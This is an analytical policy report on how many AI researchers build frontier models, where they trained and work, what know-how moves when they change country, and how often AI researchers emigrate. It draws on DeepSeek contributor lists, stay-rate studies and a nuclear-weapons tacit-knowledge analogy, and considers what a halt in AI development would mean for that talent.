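Counting model builders from the contributor list in DeepSeek's V3 report requires sorting the names by role. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025), by Amy Zegart of Stanford University's Hoover Institution and Emerson Johnston, a Stanford graduate student, does this.

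1. **Remove duplicates.** The report prints 199 names, but Shengfeng Ye and Yanhong Xu each appear twice because they did two kinds of work. That leaves 197 people.
2. **Remove non-technical staff.** The company credits 148 people with research and engineering, 30 with data annotation and 17 with business and compliance. Ye and Xu did research and engineering as well as something else, so the technical total is 150, or 76%.
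3. **Decide who was essential.** V3's list gives no ranking. The report on R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3, marks 18 of 194 people as core contributors, about 9%. Alternatively, 31 people worked on all five papers that DeepSeek had published by February 2025, or 14% of everyone credited.
4. **Find each person's origin and location**, which requires another source.

DeepSeek had 197, 150, 31 or 18 key people, depending on the cutoff. Eighteen is too low for a count of the people a new laboratory would need, because R1 could not exist without V3, and R1's core group may leave out engineers who kept V3's training run stable. Applying the 9% and 14% to Scher and colleagues' 5,000 technical staff gives about 460 to 700 people, consistent with their view that the critical staff number in the hundreds. This agreement is weak support, since they also relied on contributor lists.

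Even removing duplicates can introduce errors. Four names appear only in the R1 report's author list, and five appear only in its online archive entry. Those figures imply 199 different people, but Zegart and Johnston give 200 in a table and 201 in a note to it.

### Where DeepSeek's staff studied and worked

To trace the origins of all 223 people credited on the five papers, Zegart and Johnston looked them up in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research publications that records the institutions authors list on their papers. They found affiliations for 201. Of these, 111 (55%) had listed only Chinese institutions, 49 (24%) had listed an American one at some point, and the other 41 had ties to countries other than China and the United States.

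Of the 49, 31 had recorded American careers of a single year, nine of two to four years, and nine of five or more. Nineteen began in China, went abroad and returned. Another 11 began in the United States and ended up in China, and seven went from China to the United States and stayed. Six moved back and forth, and two of them were last in China. At least 32 were therefore in China by early 2025, and 15 had a current American affiliation.

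In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published the pair's update, which adds the papers on V3.2 (December 2025) and V4 (April 2026) and raises the number of authors to 356. Among the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Eighty (30%) had held an American affiliation at some point, up from 24% a year earlier. About 70% of the authors who had moved between countries had ended up in China. Only 13 people had spent five or more years in the United States, and most of them had returned. How long someone stayed did not predict whether they went back.

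The update has no affiliations for 85 authors, nearly a quarter of the total. The home-grown share would be 65% if all of them had spent their careers in China and 41% if none had. The higher end is more plausible. The ten authors without institutional data in the first study averaged 4.4 publications, and Zegart and Johnston took them to be junior staff, who have had less time to go abroad.

The affiliations contain errors. The first study lists four DeepSeek authors who appear never to have studied or worked in China, which is odd for people who wrote papers for a Chinese company. Its list of American institutions includes a fuel-cell manufacturer, Boston Children's Hospital and Zero to Three, a charity for infants. OpenAlex probably merged the records of DeepSeek's engineers with those of other scientists who share their names, a common problem when Chinese names are written in the Latin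 alphabet.

The records for the key team also changed strangely. In 2025, 14 of the 28 members with data had only Chinese affiliations, compared with ten of 31 in 2026. If the team is the same, several people's records gained a foreign affiliation during a year when they worked on DeepSeek's models.

False matches mostly add foreign links, so the share of DeepSeek's staff who never left China is probably above 55%. A single stray paper with an American address could also make someone who never left look like a returnee. The Economist looked at degrees instead of affiliations and found that none of R1's core contributors had one from outside China. Zegart and Johnston record stays at an American university and at Microsoft Research in Britain for one of those contributors, Daya Guo. Guo may have been a visitor or an intern, or the record may include another person with the same name.

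A larger problem is that Zegart and Johnston conclude that the United States fails to retain the people it trains after studying only people who worked for DeepSeek. Their finding that mobile researchers went home therefore leaves out Chinese researchers who trained in America and joined OpenAI or Google. Nearly everyone on a Chinese company's staff should be in China, so a figure of 70% reflects mistaken records, former employees and outside collaborators more than the rate at which Chinese researchers return. The follow-up from 2019 to 2025 avoids this problem because it starts with people who were in the United States, and it found that most Chinese researchers at American institutions stayed.

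The studies are much more useful as evidence about capacity. More than half of the staff who built DeepSeek's near-frontier models had never studied or worked abroad, and few of the rest had spent long in the United States. An American halt would leave such a laboratory nearly intact. If China halted, most of DeepSeek's staff would have no past job or degree abroad to help them move.

Zegart and Johnston also challenge the idea that DeepSeek's staff were inexperienced. DeepSeek's authors had a median of 249 citations, against 338 for those credited on OpenAI's o1 system card, but scored slightly higher on the h-index, another measure of published impact (7 against 6). The two groups look similar on these measures, but citations are weak evidence of who can run a large training job. The median for DeepSeek's authors rose to 681 in the update, partly because other researchers cited DeepSeek's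 own 2025 papers.

### Who works at the American laboratories

No public dataset reliably shows what share of staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta were born abroad. American employers must check every employee's right to work, so the companies have much of the relevant information, but they don't publish it. This lack of data became more serious in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to release two of its models to any foreign person, even inside the United States. The term broadly covers anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident (Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*).

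The available evidence covers a few small groups and one larger list. Mark Zuckerberg named 11 researchers when he announced Meta's Superintelligence Lab in June 2025. All 11 were immigrants and seven were born in China, according to a memo that the New York Times saw (Metz and Tan, 2025, *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*). Half of the lab's researchers were from China, according to a leaked list described by The Economist. Five of the 12 founders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, were of Chinese descent (zhangxinyue, 2025, *Behind the U.S.-China AI Race*). The Economist also found that 15% of the 483 GPT-5 contributors had at least one degree from a Chinese institution.

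| Group | People | What the source recorded | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's first named researchers, 2025 | 11 | Born in China | 64% |
| Meta's leaked list, 2025 | Not given | "From China" | About 50% |
| xAI's founders | 12 | Of Chinese descent | 42% |
| Contributors to GPT-5 | 483 | Any degree from China | 15% |
| US-based authors at NeurIPS 2025 | 3,514 | First degree from China | About 36% |

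These rows measure birthplace, descent and education, which can differ for the same person. Greg Yang, an xAI founder from Hunan province, studied at Harvard, so a talent tracker would probably list him under the United States. Of the five founders of Chinese descent, zhangxinyue names a Chinese university for only two, Guodong Zhang and Zihang Dai, so the Chinese share of xAI's founders could be as low as 17% if counted by first degree.

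Meta's figures cover only 11 people, whom the company recruited for their reputations. Even if they had been a random sample of all laboratory staff, seven out of 11 would be compatible with a true share of about 35% to 85%.

OpenAI's 15% has the opposite weakness, because its list includes marketing, design and leadership staff. If 24% of the names were non-technical, as in DeepSeek's V3 list, and none of those people had a Chinese degree, the share among technical staff would be 15 ÷ 0.76, or about 20%. The share would reach the conference figure of 36% only if about 200 of the 483 people were researchers. That seems too few for a company of OpenAI's size, so some of the difference between OpenAI and the conference is probably real. Some contributors' education may also have been untraceable, which would make 15% too low.

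Across American laboratories, a reasonable working range for the share of technical staff with a Chinese degree is 20% to 36%, though Meta's lab may be well above it. The range is not a reliable estimate for any single company, because OpenAI and Meta appear to differ by more than 16 percentage points.

The share from all foreign countries combined is even less certain. The best available stand-in is the share of US-based NeurIPS authors who took their first degree abroad, about two thirds, though the OpenAI evidence suggests this may be too high for some laboratories. Founders, at least, come from many countries besides China. Axios' *Immigrant founders are the norm in key U.S. AI firms* (2025) reports that the immigrant founders in IFP's study came from 25 countries, with nine from India, eight from China and three from France. An estimate that considers only Chinese researchers would miss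 most of the places where American laboratory staff could go.

### How concentrated the work is

People who build frontier models work in fewer places than conference authors do. A quarter of NeurIPS authors are outside the United States and China, largely at universities, but few companies outside those two countries train models near the frontier. The largest group of frontier staff outside the two countries is probably at Google DeepMind's headquarters in London.

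OpenAI and Anthropic are both in San Francisco, and Meta and Google have their head offices about an hour's drive away, so a halt in the United States would mainly affect one metropolitan region. No public count gives laboratory staff by city. An analyst who used the conference ranking instead would overlook Hangzhou, which is outside the three conference hubs of Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco but is where DeepSeek, one of China's best-known laboratories, has its headquarters.

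The researchers' education is much more scattered than their employment. The 49 DeepSeek authors with American ties had links to 65 institutions in 26 states, with no more than three authors linked to any one institution. Ties in China are somewhat more concentrated, with 53 of 211 authors connected to the Chinese Academy of Sciences and its institutes, 21 to Peking University and 16 to Tsinghua. Name errors inflate the American spread, but a government that wanted to stay in touch with these researchers after a halt would find them more easily through their employers than through their universities.

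### Which count suits which question

| Question | Best count | What to correct |
|---|---|---|
| How many people would a halt idle? | Contributor lists for recent models, technical roles only | Add staff on unreleased projects; remove people who have left |
| How many of them have another country to go to? | Profiles for the names on those lists | Check citizenship and residence, not only degrees |
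| Who could lead a new laboratory abroad? | Core contributors and founders, by name | Avoid percentages, since the groups are tiny |
| How many people could a rival train or recruit to replace them? | Conference authors | Separate students from experienced researchers |
| Which cities would a halt hit hardest? | Headcounts by office | Remove sales and administrative staff |

An analyst can also measure the gaps in a conference count by searching it for the technical staff named on a laboratory's contributor list. If the list has 370 technical people and 74 of them wrote a paper for NeurIPS that year, the conference captures one in five, and the analyst can multiply the laboratory's conference authors by five to estimate its technical staff. Each laboratory needs its own multiplier, which might be two for a company that publishes freely and ten for a secretive one. The matching has to use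 institutions and co-authors as well as names to avoid repeating OpenAlex's mistakes.

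## What know-how a researcher can carry to another country

If a laboratory's staff moved abroad, they would take only part of its knowledge with them, so a staff count overstates what would leave the country. Some of the laboratory's knowledge is stored on its servers, and some exists only while a particular group of people works together. The rest is in people's heads, and a halt cannot keep it in the country unless those people stay.

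### Which kinds of know-how leave with a person

Published methods are available abroad whether or not researchers move. Google researchers described the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, in a 2017 paper that anyone can read. Hiring someone who knows the literature well saves an employer some time, but a halt would not take this know-how out of use or move it to another country. It would only stop the halting country's laboratories from adding to it.

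An unpublished training recipe covers which texts to train on and in what proportions, how quickly to adjust the model's parameters, how to reward the model in the later stages of training, and which ideas the laboratory tried and dropped. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls these algorithmic secrets, which could let others train powerful models with fewer resources, and notes that developers increasingly keep them unpublished for commercial reasons. Much of a recipe is short enough to remember. For example, the finding that a method stops helping above a certain model size fits in one sentence, though it may have taken months of computing to discover. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that non-disclosure agreements and trade-secret law may protect specific information but do not stop expertise and general insights from spreading as researchers change jobs.

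Recipes also go out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given result falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a two-year-old recipe needs nine times as much computation as a current one.

Nobody can memorise a large software system or trillions of words of text, so code and data stay behind unless somebody steals them. But a researcher can remember how the software was organised and what made the data good. Yao Shunyu, who moved from OpenAI to the Chinese technology company Tencent in late 2025, rebuilt Tencent's training framework soon after he arrived, according to the Korean news report *텐센트, 차세대 AI 모델 'Hy3' 정식 공개* (김, 2026). He also discarded a large amount of training data that he thought did not improve the model, according to *姚顺雨之后，又一名前OpenAI研究员加入腾讯* (郑, 2026). Neither report suggests that he brought any of OpenAI's files.

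Judgement gained from large training runs moves with the researcher but is hard to teach. An experienced engineer can often tell whether a sudden jump in a model's error comes from a faulty chip, bad data or nothing important, and can guess which results from small experiments will hold at a hundred times the scale. Few people have had the chance to learn this, because even the richest laboratories do only a few full-scale runs a year. This judgement is of little use to an employer without the computing power for such runs.

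The hardest know-how to move is a team's working habits, including who checks whose work, how the group decides which experiments should get scarce chips, and how hardware operators and model designers warn each other about problems. A group that leaves together can take much more of this than a researcher who leaves alone, who takes only their own part.

### Why a few leavers can carry a lot

The know-how that reaches another country does not rise in proportion to the number of people who go there. Suppose a laboratory's private know-how consists of many separate pieces, and each employee knows any given piece with probability *p*, independently of the others. If *n* of them join the same new laboratory, it gains on average a share of the pieces equal to

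1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| People who join the new laboratory | Share gained if each knows 20% | Share gained if each knows 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 5 | 67% | 23% |
| 20 | 99% | 64% |
| 50 | over 99% | 92% |

The percentages are invented, but the shape of the curve matters for any estimate. A small fraction of a laboratory's staff could rebuild most of its private know-how if they came from different teams and joined the same employer. In that case, multiplying the share of researchers in the halting country by the share who leave would understate how much know-how arrives. The same calculation would overstate it if the leavers all came from one team or scattered across twenty employers. Real employees overlap in what they know, so the true curve is probably flatter than this one. Even a few missing pieces of know-how can matter a lot, because one unsolved problem can hold up a whole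 training run.

### Whether know-how can be lost: the nuclear case

The best-known study of technical knowledge that exists only in people is about nuclear weapons rather than AI. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, which they learn by doing and cannot fully put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle. They argue that designing nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge, so if design work stopped and the existing designers trained no successors, the weapons would in a qualified sense be uninvented. A government could still build them again, but it would have to reinvent much of the work instead of copying it.

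MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, which reprints a revised version of the study, presents the evidence in detail, starting with Los Alamos, the American laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. Many physicists expected a bomb to be easy to design once they had enough plutonium or enriched uranium, and the first plan for the laboratory had room for six theorists, twelve experimentalists, their assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff. Most of the unexpected work was practical, such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles and making detonators fire at the same instant.

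MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the weapons laboratories. By then designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they said the programs left out major pieces of physics. One estimated that the programs explained at best 95% of the physical phenomena and sometimes only 50%. Designers relied on a feel for which results to trust, which they had learned from senior colleagues and from tests. One had tried to write a classified textbook on weapon design and found that he couldn't. A newcomer needed about five years to become useful. Two estimates put the number of good American designers in the late 1980s at about fifty and about seventy.

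Britain's atomic bomb programme is the closest parallel to a group of AI researchers who leave a halted laboratory and start again elsewhere. Britain had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, and they wrote a manual from memory, but building a bomb still took five years. They could list the bomb's components and explain how it worked, but none of them knew how to make crucibles that molten plutonium would not attack. The Soviet team had nobody who had worked at Los Alamos, but they had a detailed description of the American bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist there who was spying for them. They took four years to build a near-copy, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original.

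The parallel has weak points, several of which MacKenzie and Spinardi raise themselves. Both countries had to produce plutonium as well as design a bomb, so the four and five years don't measure the difficulty of design alone. The first tests outside the United States all seem to have worked, which counts against the idea that the skills were very hard to acquire. The designers also had a motive to stress their own judgement, since they were arguing against a ban on nuclear testing. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of the work, MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that people prepared to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly.

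### How far the argument fits AI

The argument applies fairly well to large training runs. Like nuclear tests, these runs are expensive and rare, small experiments predict their results imperfectly, and the people who understand them best probably number in the hundreds.

The comparison with nuclear weapons fits finished models badly. Each bomb has to be manufactured, and two bombs built to the same design can differ in ways that take an expert to assess. A model is a file, and anyone who has a copy can run it without knowing how it was made. Tencent released its Hy3 model in July 2026 under a licence that lets anyone download and modify it, as The Standard's *Tencent’s Hunyuan releases Hy3, available on WorkBuddy and more* reports. If every AI researcher retired tomorrow, Hy3 would still work, and only the ability to train better models could be lost.

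People can also relearn AI skills faster than bomb design. Weapons designers could not put instruments inside a bomb without spoiling it, so in a test they could measure only the combined result of many processes and had to guess at each one. AI engineers can record every step of a training run and repeat small versions of it within hours. They also start with much more public knowledge. Published reports such as DeepSeek's describe how to train a near-frontier model, whereas the official American history of the atomic bomb, released in 1945, did not discuss the implosion design that the Soviet and British teams later copied.

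Buying equipment shortens the work but doesn't eliminate it. Mackenzie and Spinardi found that Iraq bought much of what it needed for its weapons programme before 1991 but still had to spend time learning to use it. An AI company can rent computing power and download free training software, but its staff would still need practice before they could keep thousands of chips working together for weeks.

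The biggest difference from the nuclear case is the time scale. MacKenzie and Spinardi had in mind a gap of perhaps two generations in which nobody designed weapons. A halt in one country leaves people practising everywhere else, and even after a ten-year worldwide halt, most of today's researchers would still be of working age. But their skills would decline during such a halt. Gusterson (2005), an anthropologist who studied the Livermore weapons laboratory, described how the designers who stayed after nuclear testing ended used simulations to train successors to maintain weapons they could not test. Researchers who could only do small training runs would be in much the same position.

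The loss of skill is also not enough by itself. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats it as one part of dismantling a weapons complex, along with the materials and institutions. For AI, that would mean breaking up the chip clusters and the companies as well as waiting for people to lose their skills.

### Four cases of transfer

Four recent moves give some idea of how quickly researchers have turned what they knew into a model. In the table, a model is competitive if its maker claimed it matched named rivals.

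| Who moved | Date | First or next competitive model | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang Zhilin, Carnegie Mellon University to China, where he founded Moonshot AI | Doctorate in 2019, company in March 2023 | Kimi k1.5, January 2025 | More than five years from the doctorate, 22 months from the founding |
| Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, Google DeepMind and Meta to Mistral AI | April 2023 | Mistral 7B, September 2023 | Five months |
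| Wu Yonghui, Google to ByteDance | Early 2025 | Doubao 1.5 Pro, January 2025 | Roughly zero |
| Yao Shunyu, OpenAI to Tencent | December 2025 | Hy3 preview, April 2026 | Four months |

Yang's case is the weakest evidence that returnees carried frontier know-how with them. KrASIA accurately describes him as a returnee who now leads Chinese AI development, but his best-known work from his American years, the language-model papers *Transformer-XL* and *XLNet*, was public from 2019, well before ChatGPT. He brought back a researcher's training. Moonshot started with no earlier models to build on, but it had large investors (Alibaba led a round of about $1 billion in early 2024), and its researchers could read everything other laboratories had published since those papers.

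Mistral is an example of know-how moving with a team. Of its founders, Lample and Lacroix had worked on LLaMA, the language model that Meta released in February 2023, and Mensch had worked on large language models at DeepMind. Four of the LLaMA paper's 14 authors are also among the Mistral 7B paper's 18. The company said that it assembled its team and rebuilt its training software and data processing from scratch in three months, which suggests that leaving code behind is a small obstacle for a team that includes the people who wrote it. Mistral also had €105 million from its first investors. Mistral 7B was a small model, competitive only with others near its size, so the five months it took are weak evidence of how long a frontier model would take.

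Mistral's three founders did not have to change country, because they had worked in the Paris offices of American companies and Mistral is also in Paris. If an American halt covered companies' foreign offices, many of the staff there could do the same without getting a visa, selling a house or learning a new language.

Wu helped develop Gemini as a vice president of research at Google and now heads research at the AI arm of ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, according to Mint. Around when he arrived, ByteDance released Doubao 1.5 Pro, which it compared with the best American models of the time. ByteDance therefore already had a competitive model, and the staff, data and chips behind it, so his move doesn't show how quickly a researcher's know-how can produce one in another country. Later ByteDance models may owe a good deal to Wu.

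The best-documented case is Yao. He wrote the paper on ReAct, a method in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting, during his doctorate at Princeton. VietTimes' *Rời OpenAI về Trung Quốc ở tuổi 27* reports that he joined OpenAI in August 2024 and led the development of its computer-using agent. He stayed little more than a year. Either the apprenticeship in AI is far shorter than the five years a weapons designer needed, or Tencent wanted something from him other than long experience with large training runs.

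Tencent had released several generations of its own models before Yao Shunyu joined. When it made him chief AI scientist, it also set up new departments for AI infrastructure, AI data and data computing, according to IT之家's *马化腾带 28 岁青年与广东省委书记黄坤明座谈* (2026). Tencent spent 52.78 billion yuan on capital investment in the second quarter of 2026, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, and signed a five-year deal with the American company Oracle for about 100,000 advanced chips, according to 世界新聞網's *騰訊布局AI賽道 54歲馬化騰罕同框28歲姚順雨*.

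In Tencent's own blind test with 270 experts, the full version of Hy3 scored 2.67 out of 4, against 2.51 for GLM-5.1, another Chinese model (The Decoder, *Tencent releases Hy3 open-source model*). That puts it level with good Chinese models but some way behind OpenAI. In June, Yao was still answering claims that Tencent lagged behind (Deng 2026, *Tencent’s AI chief dismisses lag concerns, says race a ‘long-term game’*).

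Yonglong Tian, a former colleague of Yao's who had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has since followed him to Tencent and become head of multimodal models, according to TechNode's *Former OpenAI researcher Yonglong Tian named Tencent Hunyuan multimodal head* (2026). If star researchers tend to attract people they have worked with, an estimate that treats each departure as independent will understate how many go to the same place.

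### Why the cases cannot show what one person contributed

Yao's contribution to Hy3 can't be isolated. Before the model came out, Tencent appointed Yao chief scientist, created three departments and greatly increased spending, all within a few months, and any of these changes could explain the improvement. A company that decides to get serious about AI hires a famous researcher and buys chips for the same reason, so the two will go together even if the researcher adds nothing. Dowson Tong, who runs Tencent's cloud business, credits Yao with simplifying the company's work, but this is weak evidence because executives rarely say that an expensive hire made no difference.

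The cases also come from news reports, and journalists write about people who take prominent jobs and release models. Someone who left a frontier laboratory, joined a company abroad and achieved little would probably not be on the list. The average of the intervals in the table would therefore describe successful moves and be too short for everyone else.

A fairer test would measure how far a company's best model trailed the world's best before and after such a hire, and compare the change with that at similar companies that made no such hire. There are too few cases for a precise answer. DeepSeek reached the edge of the frontier with a staff that had mostly never studied or worked abroad, so a returnee is evidently not necessary. Whether one speeds up progress by a month or a year is unknown, and an estimate should use a wide range.

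### When AI does part of the research

All of this assumes that know-how is held in people and documents, but some of it may now be held in models. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, with people supervising, up from under 1% in February. Both figures are the company's own, and the second relies on ratings made by its own models. Lines of code are also a poor measure of know-how, since a person may spend a day deciding what to build and then have Claude write the code.

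This may mean that restarting the work abroad would take fewer people. Suppose writing code used to take 40% of a team's time and AI now does four fifths of it. A project that once needed 100 emigrants would then need 68 (1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68) for the same output. If AI could also do 26% of the remaining work unsupervised, which Anthropic does not claim, the number would fall to about 50. That would help a new laboratory but not transform its prospects. However, the figure for research that Claude leads rose from almost nothing in six months, so a calculation made in 2027 might give a very different result.

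Researchers who emigrated would need access to a capable model. MIRI's draft treaty would let companies keep running the models they already have, so a halt alone would not cut off foreign customers. If a government restricted access separately, the researchers could fall back on openly released models, which are somewhat weaker than the best closed ones but can't be recalled once people have downloaded them.

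Alternatively, more know-how may be stored in models, which a country that halts development can lock up. If Claude makes most of the detailed decisions in a training project, the people supervising it may never learn to make them, and would then take less know-how abroad than their predecessors could. A government can guard model weights on a few servers more easily than it can guard thousands of people. But a thief who copies the weights gets all the know-how in the model at once, whereas a laboratory that recruits one researcher gets only what that person knows.

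Researchers disagree about whether language models can acquire tacit know-how. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), a paper on tacit knowledge in AI-generated science, reviews both sides. Collins and Thorne argue that scientists decide which papers to take seriously using knowledge that small, closed groups of experts build up in conversation, and that language models cannot currently access this knowledge. Budding argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge in one philosophical sense, as internal structure that shapes what a model does without being stated anywhere.

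Evidence from software tends to support Collins and Thorne for now. *PRAXIS* (2026) describes a coding agent that did not know a project's unwritten conventions, or realize that it was missing them, and submitted well-formed code that failed every test. An agent used at a new laboratory that had no record of such conventions would have the same problem, and the emigrants would have to supply them. But the paper's remedy is to extract the conventions while agents work on the code and store them alongside it, so that later agents receive them automatically. Laboratories that adopt tools like this will record some of their teams' habits in files, which stay behind when people leave.

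For the next year or two, the first reading seems closer to the truth. AI can do ordinary engineering work almost anywhere, including for a small group of emigrants, but the judgement needed to direct it is still scarce and still held mostly by people. That makes each of the few hundred most experienced researchers more valuable to a foreign laboratory than before, and the departure of any one engineer who mainly writes code less important. Estimates that weight every technical employee equally will become less accurate as automation spreads.

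## How often AI researchers have changed country

About 2% of the Chinese-origin AI researchers working in the United States leave in an ordinary year, according to the only study that has followed a fixed group of them. Other evidence points to similar or somewhat higher rates, depending on nationality and on how recently people graduated. Nearly all of this evidence comes from years when the United States had many of the best jobs in the field. A halt would change that, so the leaving rate would probably be higher than in the past.

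### A hundred researchers, six years later

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) follows up MacroPolo's sample of NeurIPS 2019 authors, which Sheehan had helped to build. Of the 675 authors in the sample, 100 had a first degree from China and were at an American institution in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and 3 were at institutions in other countries.

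If the same fraction *r* left each year, then (1 − *r*)^6 = 0.87, so *r* = 2.3%. The same calculation gives 1.7% a year for moves to China alone.

Thirteen of the 100 researchers left over six years, and the 95% interval runs from about 8% to 21%, or 1.3% to 3.8% a year. The true interval is somewhat wider, because MacroPolo sampled papers rather than individuals, and co-authors tend to make similar choices. The sample may also be missing a few people, since the percentages in the same article imply that about 108 authors with Chinese first degrees were at American institutions in 2019. If Sheehan and Zhuang could not trace the other eight, and all eight had left, the six-year figure would be 19% instead of 13%.

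The study recorded researchers' employers rather than their locations. A Google researcher who moved from California to Zurich would still be counted at an American institution, and someone working in a Chinese company's California office would be counted as having left the United States. The six years also include the pandemic. China restricted inbound travel from March 2020 until 2023, so some people who wanted to return home may have waited.

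Of the 87 who stayed, 41 work for American companies, 40 are professors, and six are finishing doctorates or doing postdoctoral research. More than half of those at companies work for Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia or Tesla, most of which employ far more people on other work than on frontier models. The sample probably includes few frontier laboratory staff, so the 2.3% is a rate for leading Chinese-origin researchers in general.

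The ten who went to China include five professors, two leaders at large technology companies and two founders of start-ups, one of whom is Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI. Only three of the 87 who stayed founded companies. These numbers are too small to prove much, but American visa rules are one possible explanation. CSET found in *Keeping Top AI Talent in the United States* that over 40% of American AI graduates who went into the private sector worked at small companies, compared with under 20% of foreign graduates. Start-ups often cannot afford to sponsor visas, and the United States has no suitable visa for foreign graduates who want to found one. This gives people who want to run their own laboratory an extra reason to go home, and a country trying to build AI laboratories needs those people most.

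### Stay rates of doctoral graduates

A stay rate is the share of foreign graduates who still live in the host country some years after finishing. CSET compiled the careers of 2,000 recent AI doctoral graduates of American universities and found that around 90% of the foreign ones took a first job in the United States, while more than 80% stayed for at least five years. Writers often combine these findings and quote a five-year stay rate of 90%. The five-year rate exceeds 90% for some nationalities, including Chinese graduates at 91%, which is equivalent to 1.9% leaving each year. For European graduates it is about 75%.

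The official figures, from the US government's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), are lower. Its *U.S. stay rates for S&E doctorates holding temporary U.S. visas* (2026) covers science and engineering as a whole and records where graduates lived on 1 February 2023.

| Graduates with temporary visas | Still in the US after about 5 years | Still in the US after about 10 years |
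|---|---|---|
| All countries, all science and engineering | 73% | 68% |
| Computer and mathematical sciences | 75% | 76% |
| From China | 83% | 85% |
| From India | 86% | 75% |
| From Iran | 97% | 96% |
| From Europe | 63% | 57% |
| From South Korea | 50% | 45% |

The two columns cover different people, with doctorates from 2017 to 2019 in the first and from 2012 to 2014 in the second, but they suggest that Chinese graduates who leave mostly do so early. India's figure falls the most. CSET cites an estimate that an Indian AI graduate whose employer applied for permanent residence would wait around 50 years for it. That wait may push some people to leave in mid-career.

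How many researchers would leave during a halt depends heavily on their nationality. Applying the return rate for Chinese researchers to everyone would understate how many South Koreans and Europeans go home. Rates that include students who went home soon after graduation are also too high for staff at frontier laboratories, who have already stayed.

Many AI lab staff do not have a doctorate. O'Brien (2024) finds that three quarters of foreign doctoral graduates stay in the United States long term, compared with half of those with master's degrees and fewer than one in five with bachelor's degrees. These rates include people who never found an American job, so they do not show how often engineers who did find one leave.

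### Why a quarter leave and most stay

*A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) matched US doctoral dissertations from 1980 to 2019 with the graduates' later publications, and counted graduates as having left if they published from a foreign institution. About 10% had left after five years, 20% after ten and 25% after fifteen. Among graduates with AI-related dissertations, between 20% and 30% had left after fifteen years, or about 1.5% to 2.4% a year.

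Much of the difference lies in who is in the denominator. Stay rates cover only foreign graduates, while Shvadron and colleagues also include Americans, who make up more than half of the total and rarely emigrate. Suppose 42 of every 100 graduates are foreign and 10 of the 100 leave within five years. If all ten are foreign, 24% of the foreign graduates have left and 76% remain, close to the official 73%. (The chart in the paper puts the five-year figure at 12%, which would give 71%.)

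The two sources agree less well at ten years. NCSES's 68% stay rate implies that about 13 of the 42 foreign graduates have left. The other seven of the 20 leavers would have to be Americans, so about 11% of the American graduates would be abroad after ten years, which seems high. Shvadron and colleagues include only graduates with at least five publications, so they miss most people who joined companies and stopped publishing, and academics may well move between countries more often. The NCSES survey samples fewer graduates abroad and gets fewer replies from them, which could make its stay rates too high. The true ten-year stay rate for foreign graduates is probably somewhat below 68%.

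The publication data also show that roughly as many graduates leave in the second five years after graduation as in the first. These data are better evidence on this point than the two columns of the official table because they follow the same graduates over time. Estimates should therefore allow for departures among people who have already stayed five years.

Few of those who leave go to China. Among the most recent graduates in the study, about half of those who emigrated went to Asia, and 40% of those who went to East or South Asia chose China. About a fifth of all emigrants in this group therefore went to China, in line with CSET's finding that fewer than 20% of departing AI graduates go there. Most of the others went to US allies such as Britain, Canada and South Korea.

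It is less clear whether the best people leave. Graduates who stayed in the United States for at least five years had slightly more publications than those who left and 10% more citations from patents, although working there may have helped them. Chinese scientists may be an exception. SCCEI's *China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, a Stanford research centre's summary of a 2026 working paper, reports that between 2003 and 2022 the strongest scientists became about 3 percentage points more likely than their weaker colleagues to go home.

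### Online profiles and recruiters' counts

Data from professional networks are much more recent but harder to interpret. *Talent in, Talent out* (2026), from the European think tank Interface, compares April 2024 with September 2025 using about 1.6 million profiles of AI professionals collected by the company Revelio Labs. It reports that the share of US workers who switched to a job abroad rose from just under 3% in 2021 to nearly 6% in 2025.

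The rise from 3% to 6% must be in the share of job changers who emigrated, since 6% of all American workers did not emigrate in a year. If one worker in seven changes jobs each year, emigration rose from 0.4% to 0.9% of the workforce. Even after doubling, that rate is no higher than the other evidence suggests. Interface also finds that more AI workers moved from the United States to Europe than the other way, for the first time in the period it has studied. France was the largest net European destination for American technology workers, and the Netherlands was gaining fastest.

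Interface reports that the share of AI workers in the United States who trained in China fell from 10.6% to 7.7% in 17 months, but much of this fall probably comes from a change in the profiles that Revelio collected or in how it classified them. If the workforce had stayed the same size, more than a quarter of the Chinese-trained workers would have left, about eight times as many as the Carnegie follow-up would predict. If none had left, the workforce would have had to grow by 38%. The share also fell from 6.2% to 4.5% in France and from 15.3% to 10.8% in Singapore, so it dropped by 27% to 29% of its starting value in all three countries. Countries with such different visa rules would be unlikely to lose the same fraction of their Chinese-trained staff at the same time. The profiles cover China poorly, so they cannot show whether workers who left moved there.

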